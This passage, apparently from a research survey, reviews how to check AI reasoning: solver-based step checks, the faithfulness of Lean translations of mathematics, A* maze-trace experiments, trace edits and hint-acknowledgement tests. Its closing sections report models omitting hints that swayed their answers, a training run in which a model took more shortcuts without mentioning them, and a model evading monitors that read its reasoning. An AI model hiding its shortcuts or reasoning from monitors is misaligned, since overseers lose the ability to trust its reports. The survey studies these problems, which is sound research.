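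In an experiment with Llama on tax law, using only the judgement of the premises raised correct answers from 53% to 64%, and using only Z3's verdicts raised them to 62.5%. Much of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from getting feedback and another attempt, whichever check triggers it. The share of unverified steps, however, fell from 39% to 8% with Z3 alone but rose to 49% with the judgement alone.

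Hu and colleagues also trained models on examples of LogicTrack's corrections to teach them to go back and revise their steps without a solver. Llama's average accuracy rose to 68.1%, higher than with LogicTrack itself, but its share of unverified steps did not fall.

### Claims about code

In arguments about code, unlike those about tax law, software can compute many of the relevant facts from the program itself. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) separate checking whether an agent's claims about the code are true from checking whether its conclusion follows from them. They built and tested only the second check. A language model turns the agent's explanation into a list of facts in Datalog, a simple logic language, and fixed rules test whether these facts support the conclusion.

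One task was to explain bugs in which a program uses a variable that has no initial value. The facts translated from each explanation must identify the variable, the place where the program uses its value, and the path the value takes from one to the other. An agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash explained 20 bugs five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of these 88, mainly because the translating model repeatedly left out facts that the explanations contained. When Sistla and colleagues ran the translation five times and combined the results, the checker confirmed 36 explanations, covering 13 of the 20 bugs.

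The checker didn't confirm any invalid explanation, which the group describes as perfect precision. But it returned "don't know" for 64 explanations, 52 of which were valid. Treating that result as a warning would produce more than four false alarms for every real problem.

The other task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The agent answered 8 of 20 questions wrong, and the checker caught 6 of those errors. In one case, the agent assumed from common naming habits that has_value() and IsEmpty() always give opposite results, and wrongly concluded that two pieces of code were equivalent. This kind of check can expose unsupported assumptions about functions because, under a rule that compares the programs' final values, two different functions aren't interchangeable unless some fact connects them.

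The missing first part matters when a claim about the code is itself false. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a C++ loop that continues while this condition is true:

```
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

Gemini repeatedly claimed that the test i < len prevents the program from reading beyond the end of the text. But C++ evaluates the left side of the condition first, so the program reads str[i] before it tests i. That read is unsafe if the search starts too far along. The conclusion that the code is safe follows from Gemini's claim, so a checker that accepts the claim as fact can't find the mistake. To find it, a checker must compare the claim with C++'s order of evaluation. Sistla and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

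## Whether the formal version means what the original meant

A verdict from a solver or proof checker applies to the original problem only if the translation kept the problem's meaning. A programmer can test a program by running it on a few inputs and checking the outputs. *The Faithfulness Gap* points out that there is no similar test for a translated sentence, because no machine can run the original sentence and compare its result with the formula's.

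A sentence may depend on conventions stated on another page. Feng and colleagues (not the group behind VeriCoT) give the example of a theorem about a vector space V in a linear algebra textbook. The theorem doesn't say which numbers the space uses, but the book explains earlier that its results cover both real and complex numbers. The translation in ProofNet, a widely used collection of undergraduate mathematics in Lean, covered only complex numbers. Experts who later re-examined the collection judged this translation unfaithful.

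### A theorem that loses its content

The extreme value theorem states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. For a function f on a non-empty compact set K, the conclusion is:

```
there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

One x has to work for every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* compares this with a translation that swaps the two halves:

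```
for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

In the second version, x can depend on y. Choosing x = y reduces the claim to f(y) ≤ f(y), which is true for any function on any set. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but it satisfies this version. Lean would accept a very short proof of it without indicating that the theorem had become trivial.

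A third version omits the requirement that K is non-empty. It is false, because an empty set contains no x. This kind of error is easier to notice, since every attempt to prove the statement fails.

Lean's arithmetic can also change a statement's meaning. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so one can prove in Lean that x = 0 solves 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks for such hazards on 13 versions of five Lean problem collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 1,518 concerned division by zero. Many warnings are harmless or repeat across versions, but 398 came with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

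These faults can make an AI system look better or worse than it is. Harmonic's system Aristotle "solved" problem 124 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. By contrast, two provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults, because the faulty statements were unprovable. After the group corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two.

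### What simple tests miss

*The Faithfulness Gap* compares several tests on more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements. In over half of the pairs, the researchers had altered the Lean version using fixed rules, such as dropping a condition. The table shows how many of the altered statements each test caught while wrongly flagging 2% to 3% of the faithful ones.

| Test | Altered statements caught |
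|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11.4% |
| Can a prover prove it? | 41.2% |
| Does its text resemble a reference version? | 30.1% |
| Does it match the original when translated back into English? | 58.9% |
| Does a language model judge it faithful? | 63.3% |
| Does it have the expected consequences? | 89.6% |

All three versions of the extreme value theorem compile. A prover can expose the false one but not the empty one, and it may also fail on a faithful statement that is hard to prove. Comparing texts works poorly because swapping two phrases can change the meaning but barely change the text, while a correct rewording can change most of the text. Translating back into English can introduce new errors. For example, a model that recognises the theorem might write out the familiar version instead of the one it was given.

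Model judges can be too strict or too lenient, and their accuracy varies widely. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human labels on 86% of definitions and 80% of theorem statements from graduate textbooks. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the same model found 91% of the known faults, but about three-quarters of the faults it reported were false alarms. In *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote among three models from different companies recognised only 9% of the faithful translations.

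### Comparing what two statements imply

The last test in the table relies on the idea that two statements with the same meaning should have the same consequences. *The Faithfulness Gap* starts from all the formal versions of a sentence that competent mathematicians would accept. A candidate F is ε-faithful if it is provably equivalent to at least a share 1 − ε of them, where ε is a small number. Nobody can list all those versions, so the test uses probes, which are other statements related to the theorem. It sorts them into two sets:

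```
forward fingerprint of F   =  the probes that F implies
backward fingerprint of F  =  the probes that imply F
```

The test then compares these sets with the ones expected from the English sentence. A translation that is too strong will imply probes it shouldn't, while one that is too weak will fail to imply some of the expected probes. Using only the forward fingerprint lowered the test's F1 score from 0.91 to 0.80.

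In one case, the original theorem was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. Uniform continuity means that, however small a difference in outputs we allow, keeping two inputs within some fixed distance of each other is enough everywhere on the interval. The translation dropped the word "closed". One probe was the claim that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. This is false because two inputs near 0 can be extremely close together and still give outputs that are far apart. The faulty translation implies this claim but the original theorem doesn't, so the test flagged the translation, and the translating model then corrected it.

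Software first alters the English statement in a known way, and a language model then writes probes that should distinguish the original from the altered version. Lean has 30 seconds to settle each implication. The score is the weighted share of probes that turn out as expected. The test accepts a translation that scores at least 0.93, rejects one below 0.78, and refers the rest to a person.

On 384 translations written by a model, the test agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.77 versus 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model judge scored 0.58. Using the test during translation to choose the best of four candidates, and showing the model any probe that its version had failed, reduced the share of unfaithful translations from 19.4% to 10.3%.

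The test also passed a faulty translation of the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements don't need inverses, and this makes the statement false. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of non-negative whole numbers is a monoid homomorphism. Its kernel is trivial because only (0,0) gives 0, but it isn't injective because (1,2) and (2,1) both give 3. A suitable probe would have exposed the error, and the test evidently didn't have one, though *The Faithfulness Gap* classes the error as a difference of convention, which no probe can detect. A separate comparison of the types of objects in the statement did flag the mismatch.

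### Why stronger provers make it harder

A deeper problem with comparing consequences is that all provable statements are logically equivalent. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent in Lean. Its library proves both, and an implication is true whenever its conclusion is. The empty and real versions of the extreme value theorem are also both provable, so the empty one is faithful to the real one by the definition in *The Faithfulness Gap*. Probes can distinguish the two only if the prover is too weak to prove the probes without using the theorem.

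Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that the two statements in each pair imply each other. In 104 of the pairs, the statements had different meanings. The model still proved both directions for 43 of these pairs under one of the four prompts and for 45 under another.

BEq+, an earlier test from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), compares a translation with a trusted formal version and limits the commands that a proof may use. When a library search finds a proof, BEq+ also checks that the proof uses the other statement. *SemantEq* instead restricts the steps of the proof. These steps must turn each statement into the other through logical rearrangement, equations or equivalences from the library, changes of variables, and simple weakenings such as dropping part of a conclusion. Software checks the finished proof and rejects it if it uses any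 other kind of step, apart from a few recorded exceptions.

This auditor accepted 330 of 407 pairs that had the same meaning and none of the 104 that didn't. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the 104 pairs were originally labeled "equivalent" and were reviewed when the group's own tools didn't accept them, although people made the final decisions. The original labels provide better evidence. Under those labels, a simpler version of the tool accepted none of 832 non-equivalent pairs, and BEq+ accepted eight.

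Strict tests reject some correct rewordings. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) proposes a test that is designed to treat a < b and a + 1 < b + 1 as different, because they compare different quantities. All these comparisons also need a trusted formal version as a reference, and a translation that copies a mistake in that version will pass.

### Longer theorems and missing context

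ShadowBench contains 178 problems at postgraduate to research level. Each comes with "shadows", smaller statements that together are equivalent to the intended theorem. A theorem with two conclusions, for instance, can have one shadow for each. A translation passes if it implies every shadow and follows from all of them together. The proofs for these checks are written in advance, so no powerful prover is searching for a proof that bypasses the translation. The results matched expert judgements 98.8% of the time.

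The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced a statement and proof that compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed for only 11.2%. Of the 110 outputs that compiled, 20 passed, 20 followed from the intended theorem but didn't imply all of it, 5 implied the intended theorem but didn't follow from it, and 65 failed in both directions. On the shorter statements in ProofNet, the gap between compiling and passing averaged only 2.1 percentage points across 16 models, so compilation is a much better guide for simple theorems.

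MathAtlas has about 52,000 theorems, definitions, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best models correctly translated 9.8% of the statements and 16.7% of the definitions. The best result was 2.6% on about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions. These were fairly small open models, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. The percentages are approximate, because the model that judged the translations agreed with people on only 75% to 80% of test cases.

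FaithAlign, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tests whether models can find the exact place where a translation goes wrong. Experts drew 4,982 links between phrases in the English and Lean versions of its 460 items and marked each link as faithful or not. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, with an F1 score of 47.8% for finding defects. It judged whether a whole translation was faithful with about 93% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations.

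The researchers also removed the surrounding text from some items, so that nobody could tell which reading was meant. Astra identified only 28.2% of these items as undecidable. When they added text that settled the reading one way or the other, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. It could handle either reading, but it usually failed to detect that the text allowed both.

### Programs that run and programs that fit the puzzle

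Logic puzzles with a single correct answer offer a check that most sentences don't. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, had models translate 230 questions from the US law school admission test into programs for Z3. In one experiment, GPT-4o could use error messages to repair its program:

| Rounds of repair allowed | Programs that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | 36.1% |
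| 1 | 96.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 36.5% |

Some of the variation in correct answers may be due to chance, but in every row, more than half of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. An error message can show that a program is malformed, but not that it leaves out one of the puzzle's rules.

Missing or mistaken rules often leave the puzzle with several answers, or none. Ni and colleagues therefore had the model write 20 programs per question, each based on a separate plan in English. They discarded every program that didn't give exactly one answer, then took a majority vote among the rest. With GPT-4, discarding these programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. The vote alone had helped little, because it still included many of the faulty programs.

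A wrong program can still give exactly one answer. In one run with GPT-4, 51 questions remained unsolved. No program survived for 19, only wrong programs survived for 16, and wrong programs outvoted a correct one for the other 16. Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the program fits the puzzle. Newer models need less help. Kimi K2.5 scored about 95% both with this method and when it simply reasoned in prose.

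### Whether tests can replace readers

Some researchers expect redundancy and consequence tests to keep making translations more faithful to the original sentences. The reduction in unfaithful translations, the gains on the law school puzzles, and the close match between ShadowBench's checks and expert judgements support this view. Others hold that someone eventually has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what the author meant.

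The tests give the second group a strong argument, because each one relies on a standard from outside the test. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, the expected consequences come from a language model's reading of the English. Mathematicians reviewed the reference statements in ShadowBench, and they still had to withdraw one problem after finding an error in its reference. The puzzle check works because each exam question is meant to have one correct answer. If a sentence has two reasonable readings, more tests can't show which one its author meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues leave the final decision to human reviewers, and *The Faithfulness Gap* recommends using its test to decide what experts should read first.

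But human readers miss many mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorems from that journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, all of which were confirmed and corrected. For another seven papers, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has merged 511 corrections to its translations.

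People therefore seem to be needed to settle what a statement was supposed to mean, but they shouldn't be the only ones looking for errors. How much they have to read varies widely. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to read a few lines based on a library that experts had already vetted. Half of the items in MathAtlas rest on chains of definitions at least 17 levels deep, and a mistake at any level can change what the final statement means.

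## Whether a valid written trace is what produces the answer

A model can write steps that are all valid and correctly translated, yet reach its answer in some other way. To study this, researchers need a task in which software can check the answer and every written step, and they need to know what the model was trained on. Mazes meet both conditions, and *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used them to test how much the validity of a trace matters.

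### A search that software can replay

The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, then a record of how the A* search algorithm had explored it, and then the path.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken from the start to an estimate of the steps left to the goal. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total from the open list, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it traces the path back to the start. The estimate never exceeds the true distance, so the path is always a shortest one.

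In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
y=2    .   #   G
y=1    #   .   .
y=0    .   S   #
      x=0 x=1 x=2
```

The trace has one line for each cell that A* adds to the open list ("create") or closes. Each line gives the cell's position, the steps so far and the estimate:

```
create 1 0 c0 c3
close  1 0 c0 c3
create 0 0 c1 c4
create 1 1 c1 c2
close  1 1 c1 c2
create 2 1 c2 c1
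close  2 1 c2 c1
create 2 2 c3 c0
close  2 2 c3 c0
```

After closing the start, A* can continue from (0,0), with a total of 5, or from (1,1), with a total of 3. It chooses (1,1) and never explores the dead end at (0,0).

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a verifier that replays each line on its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace for any of seven errors:

| Error | Example in the small maze |
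|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line leaves out one of its numbers. |
| Wall exploration | A line creates (2,0), which is a wall. |
| Invalid neighbour | A line creates (2,1) just after the trace closes (1,0), which isn't next to it. |
| Already closed | A line closes (1,1) a second time. |
| Not in open list | A line closes (2,2) before any line has created it. |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The trace finds the path through (1,1), but the model's final path starts by moving left. |
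| Goal not reached | The trace stops before it closes (2,2). |

None of these errors concerns the order A* should choose cells in, so a trace that closed the dead end before (1,1) would apparently pass. A valid trace is therefore a legal search of the maze, but not necessarily the one A* would have made.

### Correct paths after invalid traces

The group trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of one type. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. Random-wall mazes have walls scattered over the grid and can contain loops. The group then tested each network on five types of maze, using 1,000 new mazes of each type.

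The network trained on Wilson mazes found a correct path through 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The network trained on random-wall mazes solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace, so nearly one in five of its correct answers followed an invalid trace.

Longer searches widened the gap. The group trained another network on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces, compared with 51.8% on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The second figure is based on only 81 correct paths, because the network solved just 16.2% of the 500 longest mazes.

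Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct answer, but their figures support only a weaker claim about these networks. Across all five maze types, the random-wall network wrote a valid trace in 39.7% of its attempts. From this and its results on each type, we can calculate that it was right about 97% of the time after a valid trace and about 10% of the time after an invalid one. For the Wilson network, the figures are 98% and 3%. Part of this gap arises because the verifier rejects any trace that leads to a different path from the final one. But even if we count those traces as valid, both networks were right after more than 80% of valid traces.

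A broken trace usually went with a wrong answer. That would happen if the networks derived their answers from their traces, but also if hard mazes caused both kinds of error independently. A valid trace did not guarantee a matching answer, since in 7% to 8% of attempts the network wrote a legal search that reached the goal and then gave a different path.

The networks also hadn't learned a version of A* that carries over to other kinds of mazes. The Wilson network solved none of the test mazes that could contain loops. A long trace is also poor evidence that a problem was hard. The rank correlation between the lengths of the network's traces and the true A* traces was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. When the group gave the network 100 grids with open space between start and goal, it solved five, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

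### Traces from the wrong maze

In one experiment, the group shuffled the traces among the training mazes. Each maze kept its correct path but was paired with a trace from an unrelated maze with a different start and goal. Networks trained on these swapped traces learned to write a search of some other maze before solving the given maze, and none of their traces was valid.

The table shows the percentage of mazes that each network solved:

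| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random-wall, correct traces | Random-wall, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's Walk (caves with loops) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
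| Random-wall | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones for the networks trained on Wilson mazes, and much better for those trained on random-wall mazes. The second result held when the group retrained the networks from different random starting weights, and when it shuffled the traces differently.

A network can therefore become accurate on this task without writing any valid traces. But this doesn't show that the networks trained on correct traces ignored them, because the swapped networks may have learned a different method.

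Swapped traces could help for several reasons. They still have the right format and contain typical facts about mazes, such as which kinds of moves follow one another. They also give the network thousands of extra tokens before it outputs a path, and it can use the computation at each token to work on the real maze, regardless of what the token is.

Reliance on the trace might even explain why the networks trained on swapped traces did better. A network that has learned to read its path from its trace will usually fail after one bad step, while one that has learned to disregard the trace's content can't be misled by it. Results from partly swapped data fit this explanation. With smaller training sets, networks solved 64.7% of Wilson mazes when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three-quarters, but accuracy recovered when all of them were swapped. In the mixed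 sets, a network can't tell whether to rely on a given trace. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

A test with a larger model gave a different result. The group took Qwen3-8B, which was already pretrained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written as English sentences. On depth-first mazes, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after paths alone, so only the correct traces helped. All of the model's correct answers on the three loop-free maze types came with valid traces.

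The group sees these results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the original Qwen3-8B, which solved about 1% of Wilson mazes. But the version trained only on paths solved 99.7% of them, so the improvement isn't evidence that the swapped traces helped. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, training on paths alone worked best, with a 61.5% success rate, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones.

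### Training that rewards the answer

Developers usually finish training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, this training does not directly encourage valid steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained their networks this way on 10,000 more mazes. The random-wall network's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all attempts, correct answers with valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%, while those with invalid traces rose from about 11% to about 50%, so the entire gain in accuracy came from answers that a trace checker would reject.

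The types of error changed too. Across all five maze types, the share of traces that failed because of a malformed line fell from 31% to 22%, but the share that failed by closing a cell that wasn't on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. The traces looked more like A* but followed its rules less often, so someone judging them by appearance might have thought they had improved.

After this training, an invalid trace was no longer a good predictor of whether the answer was right. The random-wall network answered correctly after about 53% of its invalid traces, up from 10%, so it now often found the path without writing a valid search.

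Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The Wilson network's accuracy on its own mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct answers with valid traces rose from about 97% to 98%. The experiments don't show why the two networks differed. The network trained on swapped Wilson traces reached 99.5% accuracy and still wrote no valid traces.

### Whether to demand valid steps

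Valmeekam and colleagues argue that developers don't need to enforce the meaning of intermediate steps if accuracy is the goal. They also argue that people should check the final answer with separate tools instead of trusting the trace. They claim only that good performance doesn't require written steps to have meaning, not that the steps can never have it.

Nwadike and colleagues take the opposite view of what developers should aim for. They want evaluations to report the causal faithfulness and validity of traces separately, and training to improve both. For them, validity also requires the steps to agree with one another and with the conclusion. They want software to check this mechanically wherever possible, for example by redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, and they regard another model's opinion of the steps as weaker evidence.

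Nwadike and colleagues mainly argue that you can't tell from a correct answer whether the method is reliable or a shortcut that happened to work. Invalid steps can also do harm even when the answer is correct. A student may learn a wrong method, a programmer may look for a bug in the wrong place, and a software agent may act on a false intermediate result. Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces are often unfaithful, but they treat this as a fault to measure and reduce, not a reason to give up on traces.

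The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can check the answer without the trace. A path through a maze is easy to check by walking it, so a valid trace adds little. A model's conclusion that someone qualifies for a tax benefit is much harder to check, and the steps in the trace may be the reader's only evidence. If those steps are valid and start from true premises, they establish the conclusion even if the model reached it in some other way.

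*Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the whole written trace is the answer. The model must prove a statement from facts and rules given in English. Each step of the proof names its premises, the rule it applies and the conclusion. A mistake in any step the proof needs gives a score of zero.

They use A* to search among facts instead of cells. The cost of a fact is the depth of its derivation, and the estimate is the depth that remains before the goal. They first trained small Llama models to imitate these searches and then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards. The simplest gave 1 for a correct proof and 0 for any other. The rewards based on A* also favoured short searches. If x is the total priority score (cost so far plus estimate) of the facts a proof uses, and x* is the total for A*'s own search, the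 reward for a correct proof follows this rule:

reward = 2^(1 − x/x*)

A correct proof as efficient as A*'s earns 1, one with twice the total earns ½, and an invalid proof earns nothing.

On ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model from almost no correct proofs to 93.5% at best. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model given examples in its prompt but no such training, scored 79.6%. The simple reward produced the highest accuracy, while the A*-based rewards produced shorter searches but somewhat lower accuracy. On DeepRD, a second collection with much larger searches, imitating A* with a perfect estimate gave poor accuracy. The models learned more from searches with no estimate, probably because they couldn't compute the perfect estimate themselves.

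These results show that small models can learn to write fully valid reasoning when the reward requires it, but not that each written step caused the next. A model could find a proof early and then write it out. That possibility doesn't matter to someone who only needs a valid proof, but it does matter to someone studying how the model works.

### Editing the text to test causation

Comparing a model's traces with its answers can't show whether the traces cause the answers. Valmeekam and colleagues compared networks trained differently but didn't edit the traces of any one network. Editing a trace partway through, as in the earlier example of changing (1,5) to (1,7), is a more direct test.

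The table compares that edit with three others to the same trace, (3,0), (2,3), (1,5), (0,6):

| Edit | Expected result if the model relies on the steps | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after (2,3) and ask for the answer. | The model is wrong more often. | The remaining steps may be easy enough to do without writing. |
| Change (1,5) to (1,7). | The model writes (0,8) and answers 8. | A model that notices the mistake and corrects it will answer 6. |
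| Write the same states as sentences. | The answer stays 6. | Unfamiliar wording may cause new mistakes. |
| Replace the trace with one from another program. | The model gives the other program's answer, or fails. | The model may ignore a trace that obviously doesn't fit. |

Changing one number is the most informative of these tests because we can predict a particular new answer if the model uses the trace. Deleting the text tests only whether the model needs some text. A network trained on swapped maze traces would probably do badly without a trace, since it has always written one before its answer. But its trace describes a search of an unrelated maze, so moving one cell in it shouldn't change the network's path in any predictable way. A deletion test could therefore suggest that the network relies on the content of its trace when it only needs a trace to be present.

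An answer of 8 shows that the model can use the edited number, and probably did so in this run. In the original run, however, the model may have already computed 6 internally, and the trace may merely have matched it. Repeating the test at different steps and on many problems makes that less likely.

Rahmani made this kind of edit in an experiment with Code World Model. Supplying the correct next line at each step restored the model's accuracy on long programs, so the later states depended on the text before them. The model had learned from millions of valid traces, and its task was to write them.

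The evidence on ordinary written reasoning is more mixed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a study in which Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Claude models, reworded it and inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Causal faithfulness therefore seems to be a property of a particular model on a particular task, and a test on arithmetic may be weak evidence of faithfulness on legal questions.

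Researchers can also use edits in training. Nwadike and colleagues point to methods that reward a model when changing an important step changes its answer, or penalise it when its answer stays the same after its reasoning is corrupted. Unlike a validity check, these methods address causal faithfulness directly. But they could teach a model to follow an obvious mistake instead of correcting it, so the edits need careful design.

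### Hints that models leave out

A more common test changes the question instead of the reasoning. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of almost 36,000 runs with hints. For each switch, Young checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

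Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The type of hint mattered more:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation. | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer. | 53.9% |
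| Data attached to the question lists this answer. | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer. | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission. | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method searched for key phrases, then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and a rate for the professor hint of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Much of that difference probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without saying that the opinion affected the answer. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition and changes to the model may explain the difference.

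A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A checker that receives only the final answer would therefore usually miss the hint's influence.

Hint tests show only whether a model reports one known influence, not whether its written steps produced its answer. A model might mention the professor and then write steps that don't affect its answer. It might also leave the professor out even though the hint influenced the answer through the steps, for instance by leading the model to interpret a fact in the professor's favour. Every step in such an argument could pass a logic checker if the translation supplied suitable premises.

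Reading the text alone is a weak way to spot unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on reasoning that two benchmarks had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They averaged the accuracy on the two groups, so guessing scores 50%. Methods that use only signals from the text scored 53.3%. For reasoning by a Qwen3 model, a language model acting as judge averaged 57.5% over five datasets, and a test that cuts the reasoning short averaged 60.7%. Their own detector, which also uses the network's activations, reached 74.9%.

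That detector was trained on the same kind of labels, so any mistakes in the labels affect it too. The shortening test's low score might mean that the test is poor, or that the labels describe something other than whether the answer depends on the text. Even the best detector was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Training against a checker

If developers reward a model for passing a check, its text may change more than its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from the company's products, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to that reasoning.

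Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was one small run, but a monitor that searched for suspicious words would have rated its reasoning as improved.

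A formal checker is harder to satisfy by rewording, since a model can't make an illegal maze step pass by describing it differently. But a reward for valid steps and a correct answer doesn't require the steps to produce the answer. A network could find the path internally and then write a legal search that ends in the same place. Its traces would pass every time, so a rising pass rate would not be evidence of causal faithfulness.

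A model has more ways to pass a check that depends on a translation. Besides dropping caveats, as in VeriCoT's tax example, it could learn to phrase its steps so that the translator adds the premises they need.

One remedy is to compute the answer from the trace. In the maze task, software could read the path from the list of closed cells and ignore the path the network writes afterwards. The trace would then determine the answer, so the two couldn't mismatch. Models that write a program for an interpreter to run already work this way. The remedy works only if the steps fully determine the answer, which rules out most open-ended questions. It also doesn't explain why the model wrote that program and not another.

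Developers can also keep a check out of training and use it only to measure the result. Google does this for written reasoning and cites the run with the accidental penalty as an example of why. Edits to the text work well as this kind of check because researchers can choose new ones after training ends.

How much a trace can reveal also depends on how much the model needs to write. Frontier models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning, but the text still seems to matter on the hardest tasks. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's model can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. A valid trace is therefore more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer when the model can't solve the problem without writing. Researchers can estimate which problems those are by asking the model for the answer alone.

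## Reading program states from a model's activations

Editing a written trace tests whether the model uses the text, but doesn't show what the network computes between tokens. A model that answers immediately writes no trace to edit. Researchers therefore also train probes to predict program states from the network's hidden states.

### A robot whose steps the model never saw

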